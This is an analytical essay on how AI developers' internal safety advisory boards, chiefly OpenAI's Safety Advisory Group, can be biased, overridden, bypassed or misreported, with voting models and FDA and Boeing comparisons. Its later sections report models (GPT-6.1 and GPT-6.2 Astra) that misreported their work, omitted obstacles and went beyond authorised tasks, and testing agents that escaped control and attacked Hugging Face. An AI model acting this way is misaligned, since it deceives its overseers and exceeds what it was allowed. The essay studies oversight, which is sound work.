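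OpenAI's actions since then have been somewhat reassuring. The three had feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. However, Apollo can't publish information that rests only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. An employee might still worry that a request for confirmation would show managers who had been talking.

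The SAG could lose information this way even if none of its own members feared reprisal. A tester who is unsure what is allowed might describe a worrying result in milder terms, or leave a doubt out of the Capabilities Report because it came up in a conversation with an outside evaluator.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who left OpenAI after the three dismissals, made a different complaint in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

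Robinson's criticism was mainly about confidence. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described a safety approach that "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He argued that people who succeeded through extreme confidence don't easily find the humility the work now needs. OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems appear, which it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thought this was no longer good enough and wanted AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. He compared the labs with industries such as nuclear power, where engineers build in enough redundancy that a single failure should not cause a disaster.

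OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both that year. But those pauses came after serious incidents, so they don't fully answer a complaint about waiting for problems to appear.

If Robinson is right, a board's advice might be biased less by loyalty to a unit than by an outlook the whole company shares. Members from product, research and security could disagree about the launch date and still all assume that engineers will fix whatever goes wrong. Choosing members from more units would not correct that. Protecting them from reprisals wouldn't either, because they would sincerely believe their advice. Robinson is one person, and his account doesn't show how the SAG reached any particular recommendation, but few people outside the group can have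 seen as much of the material behind OpenAI's launches.

He also considered staying to push for change. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought this was nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. Resigning let him speak freely, but it also meant one more worried person had left the company, and OpenAI chooses the SAG's members from within the company.

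## How members' views become one recommendation

In the five-member example, the chief executive receives one recommendation, but the members may have five different opinions. They can vote, talk until they agree, or leave the choice to the chair. Their method affects how much harm one member's conflict can do.

### Counting votes

Suppose each of a board's five members votes either to launch the model or to hold it back. Each is right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe, and the members make mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right about 84% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three members are.

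Now suppose the product and research members always vote to launch. The board can stop an unsafe model only if the other three all vote to hold, which happens about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If instead the product member always votes to launch and the security member always votes to hold, their votes cancel out and the other three decide. The board then stops an unsafe model about 78% of the time.

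| How the five members vote | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All five follow their own judgement | 84% | 84% |
| Two drop half of their objections | 62% | 91% |
| One always votes to launch | 65% | 92% |
| Two always vote to launch | 34% | 97% |
| One always votes to launch, one always to hold | 78% | 78% |

Loyalty in practice probably looks more like the second row than the fourth. Two members who voice only half of their objections do slightly more damage than one who never objects, and they are much harder to identify.

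An executive who notices needless delays more than near-misses might prefer a board with two committed supporters of launching to one whose members all follow their own judgement. If 20 of every 100 models are unsafe, the board with two committed supporters clears about 91 of the 100, including 13 unsafe ones. The other board clears about 70, including three unsafe ones.

The opposing pair does less damage because the board only loses two useful opinions and performs like a board of three. It would do equally well if the two supporters of launching recused themselves. The calculation leaves out argument, but opposed advisers can also help by rebutting each other, as in the models of expert advice.

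### Shared evidence and a dominant chair

The 84% figure depends heavily on independence, and members who all read the same Capabilities Report are not independent. Suppose the report misleads all five members in one case out of five. Each member must then be right 87.5% of the time when the report is sound to keep an overall accuracy of 70%. The majority is right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. Adding members barely helps, because even a board of a hundred would be wrong whenever the report misled everyone. If all five members always draw the same conclusion, the board is no more accurate than one member.

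Majority voting amplifies any tendency the members share, including a tendency to be wrong, so a shared outlook can make a majority worse than one member. If the confidence that David Robinson described at OpenAI cut each member's chance of recognising an unsafe model to 45%, a majority of five would stop only 41% of unsafe models.

A dominant chair also reduces the number of independent opinions. Suppose the chair speaks first, and each of the other four members adopts the chair's view half the time and otherwise votes on their own judgement. With an honest chair, the board is right about 73% of the time, hardly better than the chair alone. If the chair always favours launching, the board stops only 13% of unsafe models. It would stop 65% if the member with that bias were an ordinary one to whom nobody deferred.

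Nobody has published figures on how often safety board members defer to a chair, so the 50% is only an illustration. But it suggests that a chair can have this much influence without any formal power. The SAG chair's power to make final decisions could add to it. A simple precaution is for the chair to speak last.

### What consensus requires

A board that works by consensus needs a default for when its members can't agree. If the default is to hold the model, any member can stop a launch. Five honest members who are right 70% of the time and never change their minds would then stop 99.8% of unsafe models but clear only 17% of safe ones. If the default is to launch, the same five would clear 99.8% of safe models but stop only 17% of unsafe ones. A single member who always favours launching could then prevent the board from ever recommending a hold.

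In practice, members do change their minds, or at least their wording. The safety member might accept a launch in exchange for a promise to repair the weak safeguard, while the product member gets "within two weeks" changed to "as soon as practicable", so that everyone can sign. This bargaining may produce a better plan than a yes-or-no vote would, such as a limited release that nobody had proposed at the start. It may also produce a sentence so vague that members interpret it differently, and the chief executive can't tell from the signatures which has happened.

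A deadline gives more power to members who benefit from the default outcome. If a launch is planned in ten days and will go ahead unless the board objects, the product member can prolong the discussion until the deadline passes.

### How members distort their evidence

So far each member has been simply for or against the launch. But evidence varies in strength, and a board could in principle decide better by pooling its members' evidence than by counting their votes. If two members are almost certain that a model is dangerous and the other three think it is probably safe, the board votes three to two to launch, although the combined evidence might favour a hold.

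Li, Rosen and Suen (2001), in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, explain why a committee may still be right to vote when its members hold private evidence and have conflicting preferences about the decision. Members of a safety review board, for example, might disagree about whether a needless delay is worse than a dangerous launch. If the committee asked members for their exact evidence and added it up, each would have a reason to describe awkward findings vaguely or to exaggerate, as when an executive averages risk ratings.

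A vote limits exaggeration by limiting what members can express. The product member can't vote to launch more strongly than anyone else. The committee loses detail, since a hesitant vote counts as much as a confident one, but votes are harder to manipulate. Rough risk categories can stay credible when exact numbers can't for a similar reason. Members can still distort the discussion before the vote by choosing what to tell each other.

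Li and colleagues also found that each member is more cautious about casting the deciding vote than about deciding alone. A member's vote affects the outcome only when the other votes leave it undecided, and from that the member can infer something about what the others saw.

This can partly make up for members whose bias everyone knows about. Suppose again that the product and research members always vote to launch, that safe and unsafe models are equally common, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The legal member finds the evidence reassuring, but their vote matters only if the safety and security members both vote to hold. If those two vote on their own judgement, the three honest members together have two alarming readings and one reassuring one, so the model has a 70% chance of being unsafe. The legal member should therefore vote to hold, despite their reading.

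If all three members always reasoned this way, their votes would provide no information. In the stable pattern, each member votes to hold after every alarming reading and after about 31% of reassuring ones. The board then stops 50% of unsafe models instead of 34%, but also 14% of safe ones instead of 3%.

Busy people probably do not vote with this much calculation. They would also have to know who was biased and by how much. A board that guessed wrongly could discount an honest colleague or needlessly delay safe models.

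### United fronts

Members may also care about looking competent. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) study a committee whose members start with the same view of a project, have private information about it, and want outsiders to consider them well informed. They find that such a committee shows a united front even if its members disagreed in private.

Disagreement is embarrassing because it makes both experts look less able. Suppose half of all experts are able and are right 90% of the time, while the rest guess and are right 50% of the time, so the average is again 70%. An outsider who picks two experts at random starts with a 50% chance that either one is able. The outsider should raise that chance to 57% if they agree and lower it to 40% if they disagree. Both experts, including the one who was right, therefore gain by hiding their disagreement.

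Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive. If everyone expects a project to be a bad idea, approving it suggests that the members all saw good evidence for it, while rejecting it could hide a disagreement. On a board that expects most models to be safe, the unconventional advice is to hold. Concern for reputation could therefore make members more cautious, though the security member's hopes of promotion might easily outweigh it.

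Concern for reputation does more harm when members also want different outcomes. Members whose preferences are far from the decisive voter's then manipulate their information and vote strategically. Visser and Swank conclude that the best voting rule balances how well members share information against how closely the decisive voter's interests match the public's. For instance, giving the safety member the decisive vote might protect the public better but lead the product and research members to say less.

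If the board hides its members' disagreements, the chief executive loses information that is useful even when every member is honest. We return to the example of five independent members and assume that 20% of models are unsafe.

| What the chief executive hears | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The board voted 5–0 to launch | 0.4% |
| The board recommends launching, with no count | 5% |
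| The board voted 3–2 to launch | 10% |

Publishing members' disagreements can lead them to disagree in private instead. Visser, Swank and Swank (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that a committee forced to publish verbatim transcripts will hold pre-meetings out of public view. Their case study of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers what they call suggestive evidence. On a safety review board, written ratings would be less useful if the product and research members had privately agreed on theirs beforehand.

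### Votes at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the largest public record of conflicted experts voting on safety. Its advisory committees, made up mostly of outside scientists, vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits exceed its risks. Like the SAG, the committees advise, and the agency makes the final decision.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Members recused themselves or had to withdraw in only 1% of cases. Lurie and colleagues compared the votes of people with and without conflicts for 76 meetings about specific products.

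Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one at the same meeting. Surprisingly, members with ties to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) showed no significant difference, while those with ties to a competitor of the sponsor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed any outcome.

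The FDA objected to the interpretation. A member who owns shares in a competitor and votes for the sponsor's drug is voting against their own financial interest, so the agency argued that the result was evidence against corruption. Lurie and colleagues had suggested that a tie to any drug company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If so, a member with a financial tie to one company might also be sympathetic to its rivals.

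The agency then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which added meetings up to early 2008 and included committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. The researchers found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests. Excluding members with conflicts would have changed seven of 139 outcomes, mostly by creating or breaking ties. The one clear reversal would have been of a 9–6 vote that the benefits of the vaccine FluMist exceeded its risks for certain young children.

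Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, reached a different conclusion after analysing 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant difference from members with no ties.

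The association was strongest for members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor, whose odds of voting for the sponsor were almost five times as high. *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The Incidental Economist, 2014) gives the chance of a vote for the sponsor as 52% overall, 63% for members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, and 84% for members who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

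| Study | Ties to the sponsor | Ties to competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39), from 11 meetings | Relative risk 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28), from 18 meetings |
| Ackerley and colleagues | Relative risk 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10), from 39 meetings | Relative risk 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29), from 57 meetings |
| Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.49 for the sponsor alone, 1.16 for sponsor and competitors | No detectable bias |

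A relative risk above 1 means members with the tie were more likely to vote for the product, and the 95% confidence interval is in brackets.

### Why the FDA studies seem to disagree

Sample size partly explains why the two studies' results differ. Lurie and colleagues excluded unanimous votes, which can't show whether members with conflicts vote differently from their colleagues, and only 11 of the remaining meetings involved a tie to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter's rise from 52% to 63% is a relative risk of about 1.2, which is well inside Lurie and colleagues' very wide confidence interval, so the two results are compatible.

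This explanation doesn't fit the result from Ackerley and colleagues, whose interval has an upper limit of 1.10. But the earlier studies put everyone with a tie to the sponsor in one group, apparently including members who also had ties to competitors. If most of the group had ties to both, averaging could have hidden a real effect among members tied only to the sponsor. The studies also covered different years and products, and Pham-Kanter used several questions per meeting, while Lurie and colleagues chose one. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

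The apparent effect of conflicts on members' votes can reverse depending on how a conflict is defined. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts had a weak tendency to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure, but a significant tendency to vote against it under a broader one. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, also describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed.

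The same review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to support the product, with odds 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. Many of them may have spoken because they already supported it. But the FDA also screens its committee members for conflicts, and excludes those with the largest interests or stops them voting. The mixed results for members therefore come from ties that the agency considered tolerable, and may understate the effect of conflicts on a board without such screening.

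Members with and without conflicts voted very differently at an unusually contentious meeting in 2005, when a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues, citing press reports, note that 93% of the votes by people who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes by people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. The meeting drew attention because it was so striking, so it is a poor guide to the average meeting, but a safety review board's hardest decisions may be unusual too.

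None of these studies assigned ties at random. Companies seek out leading specialists, who may vote differently because they know more. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that characteristics such as expertise drove members' votes. When a change in the law effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and, unexpectedly, votes for approval increased. A developer that barred everyone connected with a model might also lose the people most able to criticise it.

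The studies also provide little evidence about dominant chairs. Lurie and colleagues could not adjust for how forceful a chair was. Some chairs did have conflicts. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* covers 476 individual votes. People with a conflict cast 74 of them, including ten by chairs, and all had waivers that allowed them to vote.

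### From drug companies to home units

An FDA adviser who does paid consulting for a drug company usually has another employer, such as a university. The company can stop paying the adviser, but it can't deny them a promotion at their main job or assign them a worse project there. A product leader on a safety review board has a manager who can do both, so the pressure on them could be much stronger, even if none of their pay depends on the launch.

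Pham-Kanter's comparison between exclusive and multiple ties may still be relevant to safety review boards. An adviser who works for several competing companies may have no particular reason to please one of them, and may know the alternatives better. Most board members have one employer and one home unit, so their ties look more like exclusive ones. A company can't easily create multiple ties by giving members a second unit, because both units may want the same launch.

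The money itself may explain little of the effect. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that drug committee meetings in 2006 had weak or statistically insignificant effects on share prices, so a member with a modest shareholding would usually have gained or lost very little from the vote. That makes it more plausible that familiarity, gratitude or a shared outlook is involved. The large association for advisory board members, who work with the company's staff, also fits this explanation. But companies presumably invite experts who already think well of their products, in which case their favorable opinion came before the tie.

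There is little direct evidence on non-financial loyalty. A working-paper version of Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* linked members' votes to their associations with advocacy groups, but the published article's abstract doesn't mention this result. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines how often FDA committees' patient and consumer representatives are active in groups that drug companies fund. These ties are closer to loyalty to a unit, because the money goes to the organisation rather than the member, but the study was designed to measure how common they are, not how they affect votes.

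Hospital research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on patients may go ahead, look more like a developer's board. Many of their members work at the institution whose researchers they judge, and unlike an FDA committee, the boards can refuse approval. Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of these boards at American academic medical centres for *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (2006). They found that ties to industry were common and that some members had voted on studies in which those ties gave them a stake. In a follow-up survey about a decade later, a larger share of members with such a stake said they always disclosed it.

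Both surveys relied on what members were willing to admit, and they asked about money from companies. A cardiologist who votes on a study by the head of cardiology is in much the same position as the research member judging a colleague's model. But if no company pays the cardiologist, a survey of industry ties would record no conflict.

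## What executives do with the advice

If the five-member board votes four to one for the three-week retest, the chief executive could respond in any of the ways below.

| What the executive does | In the five-member example | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Orders the retest | A decision that matches the advice |
| Override | Launches on the planned date anyway | A decision that contradicts the advice |
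| Bypass | Launches before the board has met | No advice, although the rules required some |
| Misreporting | Tells the directors that the board approved the launch | A statement that contradicts the board's minutes |

An override can be proper, since an executive who openly rejects the board's advice takes responsibility for the result. Misreporting is worse in one respect than an override or a bypass, because the people who could have objected don't find out that the board was overridden or bypassed.

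### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and each can put effort into finding out which is which. A superior who finds out picks their own preferred project. A superior who doesn't would rather do nothing than choose blindly, so they approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes if the two have reasonably close interests. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

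An advisory board can decide launches in the same way. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A chief executive with a company to run is unlikely to have studied the safeguards of all three as closely as the SAG was supposed to, so on routine launches the group's recommendation may effectively be the decision. The board could have the least real authority over the launch that the whole company is waiting for, because the chief executive has more reason to study the evidence personally and has probably formed a view before the advice arrives.

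Aghion and Tirole also found that a superior who investigates more discourages the subordinate from investigating. Suppose a board would understand 80% of launches if the chief executive investigated none, and that this share falls in proportion to the share the executive investigates. If the executive properly investigates 10% of launches, the board understands 72%, and at least one of them understands about 75%. If the executive investigates half, the board understands only 40%, and at least one of them understands 70%, slightly less than before even though the executive investigates five times as many launches.

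Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that an uninformed superior does nothing. This fits AI developers badly, because a developer with a launch date may go ahead unless somebody stops it. In that case, an executive who doesn't understand the evidence or trust the board would launch, and the board would have no real authority however much it knew.

The same distinction explains how a board with a veto can be weak. Suppose an advisory board recognises 80% of unsafe models and the chief executive follows nine in ten of its warnings. Together they stop 72% of unsafe models. Now suppose a board with a veto recognises only 30%, because the research unit writes its reports and its members have an afternoon to read them. That board can't stop more than 30%. It has full formal authority, but the people who prepare the evidence have most of the real authority. A board also can't veto a model that is never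 submitted to it.

### Expecting to lose

Members who know their chief executive will try to predict how the executive will respond before they give advice. Suppose the safety member thinks that a three-week delay would do 10 units of good and a limited release would do 6. The executive would agree to a delay 30% of the time and to a limited release 80% of the time. Asking for the delay would therefore do 3 units of good on average, and asking for the limited release would do 4.8, so a member who cares only about safety should ask for the weaker measure.

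Asking for the delay first becomes the better choice, worth 5.1 units, if an executive who rejects it would still accept a limited release half the time. Members are therefore most likely to soften their advice when they expect a refusal to end the discussion. If the executive usually splits the difference, members may be tempted to ask for more than they want, such as six weeks in the hope of getting three.

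Softened advice makes the board look more influential than it is. If the board thinks a delay is the best option but recommends a limited release, and the executive agrees, the records show that the executive accepted the board's advice. If a company's leadership has never overridden its safety board, it may trust the board completely, or the board may have become good at guessing what leadership will allow. Softened advice also leaves the executive to decide without knowing that the board preferred a delay.

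A member with divided loyalties can also use such a prediction to hide their motives. When the product member says the chief executive will never agree to a delay, the others can't easily tell whether the member is giving a realistic warning, trying to stop the board from considering a delay, or both.

Members may also save their objections for riskier launches. Suppose a company launches six models a year, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the board wants to stop every launch with a risk above 0.5. The higher the risk, the more the board gains by stopping the launch. But the chief executive will listen to only one strong objection a year, so the board has to weigh each launch against the worse ones that might follow. It can work out its best policy by reasoning backwards from the last launch of the year.

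| Launch | Lowest risk that draws an objection |
|---|---|
| First | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.74 |
| Fourth | 0.70 |
| Fifth | 0.63 |
| Sixth | 0.50 |

The board would not object to a model with a risk of 0.72 in the first half of the year, but would in the second half if it still had its objection left. On average, three of the six launches would deserve an objection, but the board would object to at most one. An executive who heard one serious warning a year might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the other five launches had been fine.

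No real executive has a fixed limit on how many objections they will accept, and a board that gives good reasons may earn the right to object more often. But members will hold back objections if they believe there is a limit. OpenAI's rule that leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes this easy to believe, even if leadership rarely uses it.

### Three features of GPT-4

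The best-documented claims that an AI developer's chief executive misreported a safety board's position concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Journalists made the claims public in their accounts of the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them, and he returned within days. Some of the claims came up again in sworn testimony in 2026, when an Oakland court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

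The earliest episode dates from the winter of 2022. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described it in a book based on insider accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

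If this is accurate, the directors received a false report of the DSB's position, but Altman may not have known it was false. Someone may have briefed him badly, or he may have mistaken a favourable discussion for an approval. The DSB's minutes and a record of what Altman was told would help settle the matter.

If Altman did misstate the DSB's position deliberately, he presumably thought that its approval would reassure the directors. That would mean the DSB's reputation had some influence even when its decisions had no effect.

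### Microsoft's test in India

The directors also learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal, adds that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman attended that meeting but did not mention the test.

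Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test at the 2026 trial. According to CryptoRank, she said that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. She said the model itself posed no major risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because she wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably".

On this account Microsoft bypassed the DSB, even though some of the DSB's members were its own employees. No public evidence shows whether those members didn't know about the test or knew and said nothing. The test also shows the limits of a formal right to approve, because Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in and needed nothing further from the board to run the test.

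A separate criticism of Altman is that he didn't tell the directors about the test. How serious that is depends on whether he knew about it during that meeting, and his silence alone can't prove that he did. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* nevertheless describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire him.

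Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that building very advanced AI takes a great deal of money. She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Both answers helped OpenAI against Musk, but neither is evidence about whether Microsoft skipped the review.

### Murati and the model that "needed no review"

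Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct testimony, in a video deposition shown to the court in the second week of the trial. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

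*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* says that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and that Jason Kwon headed the legal department at the time. Windows Central had already described a screenshot, purportedly from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman said the legal team had cleared the model to skip the joint board. OpenAI's lead counsel reportedly contradicted him.

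By Murati's account, she then had the DSB review the model. The advice that Altman allegedly misreported came from the lawyers, not the DSB. But if she had believed him, the model would have skipped the DSB's review while appearing to comply with the rules, and she would have sincerely told everyone else that the lawyers had approved skipping it. Murati was senior enough to check with the company's top lawyer. An engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have gone ahead with the launch.

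Altman also testified. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he portrayed Musk as a man who wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, while Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility by citing Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have given a detailed public answer to the claim about the DSB. An honest misunderstanding is possible. GPT-4 Turbo was an update to a model OpenAI had already released, and someone could have mistaken a lawyer's remark that some updates needed no review for clearance of this one.

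Murati's testimony carries considerable weight because she was part of the conversation, spoke under oath and apparently had messages from the time. But she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her own conduct was mixed. Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026) that Murati helped start the complaints against Altman, then was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. She described her concerns as "completely management related", so her evidence supports the claim that Altman told her something untrue about the need for a review, but not the claim that she thought the model was dangerous.

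Toner's testimony is broader. She said that Murati's and Sutskever's accounts had strengthened the directors' own concerns about a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes testimony in which Murati likewise complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. A pattern makes each episode more believable. However, Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and a director who has come to distrust an executive may mistake confusion for deceit.

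All three episodes took place before OpenAI announced the SAG in December 2023. They show how an executive or a partner might get around a safety board, but they aren't evidence about how OpenAI's leadership has treated the SAG.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the details to The Wall Street Journal. The model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

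Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced this on the eve of a conference for the developers who were waiting for the model, which a company that cared only about its launch schedule would be very unlikely to do.

The decision was also easier than it might have been. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and Sol and Luna the week before, and that more models would follow soon, according to the company. Customers still had a very capable model to use. Regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely after the attack on Hugging Face, so releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have been unusually damaging. The decision is good evidence that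 OpenAI can hold back a finished model, but weaker evidence that it would hold back its only competitive one.

The SAG's part in the decision is unknown. OpenAI's public explanation came from Jain and does not identify who first proposed holding the model back. The SAG may have recommended this and leadership may have agreed. Jain's teams may have reached the conclusion before the SAG received a full set of reports, since the reported faults concerned the model's behavior, not a newly crossed capability threshold. Or the SAG may have recommended a limited release, and leadership may have overridden it by choosing to be stricter.

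Only the first of these possibilities would show leadership accepting unwelcome advice from the SAG. If observers credit the safety board with every cautious decision and the chief executive with every reckless one, no decision can count as evidence that the board was weak. OpenAI's employees may be better placed to find out which possibility is correct, because the company has promised them summaries of the SAG's recommendations on request.

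Caution about a release also doesn't show how carefully the company treats models before then. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and that it recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has since strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

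Even if California proves that OpenAI broke its own policies, that would not necessarily mean anyone bypassed the SAG. An engineer who fails to monitor a test has broken a rule, but perhaps not one about review. To prove a bypass, the state would have to show that the rules required the SAG to review the tests and that someone went ahead without that review.

### GPT-6.2 and the word "may"

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

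In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. The company may have greatly reduced the problem since then, or it may have accepted more of it than it would have in September. The finding doesn't show which, because it compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1.

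Somebody had to judge that this remaining fault was acceptable. The system card says only that "we determined" the risk ratings, so a reader can't tell whether the SAG agreed with them, disputed one, or proposed conditions that leadership rejected.

OpenAI's November statement that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group doesn't show that the group took part in any particular decision, including those on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

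If leadership chooses which determinations the SAG sees, that choice gives leadership real authority. An executive who wants support could send the group the decisions it is likely to endorse and settle the others elsewhere. Leadership might then accept every recommendation, but the group would still have little influence. The SAG would have more influence if an executive who wanted help sent it only the closest calls, although leadership would probably reject more of its recommendations.

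## Board rules and reporting lines that protect advice

A rule that corrects one distortion in a board's advice may leave the others in place, and most rules take up some of the board's time or reduce the knowledge available to it. In the five-member example, giving the security member a different manager would ease the concern about promotion, but it wouldn't change how the research member reads a worrying test. If all five members were asked to declare their ties, the chief executive would learn more about each of them, but the declarations could make some of their advice worse.

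### Boeing's unit members

Efforts to protect employees who judge their own company's work are unusually well documented in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. More than 1,000 people do this work, and the FAA calls them unit members. Like members of a safety review board, they may have to reject something that close colleagues badly want approved.

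In November 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the 737 MAX, it surveyed more than 520 employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The House Transportation Committee, whose Democratic majority staff investigated the aircraft, reported that 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. The causes they named included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from having two roles.

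Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. But DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who led the investigation, noted that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey measured how people felt, but not whether anyone approved something they should have rejected. In a later penalty case, the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on unit members in 2018 and 2019, and that employees in two units had reported to managers who did not hold approved posts. The FAA also found that the members had done their jobs despite the alleged pressure.

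Congress changed the law in December 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* makes it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and the supervisor can be fined personally. Interference means either blatant behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly, or other duties that conflict with the member's FAA work.

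The second definition is more unusual because it counts a badly designed job as interference, even if nobody threatens anyone. The first would probably not cover the manager in the five-member example, who can pass over the security member in the spring without doing anything blatant.

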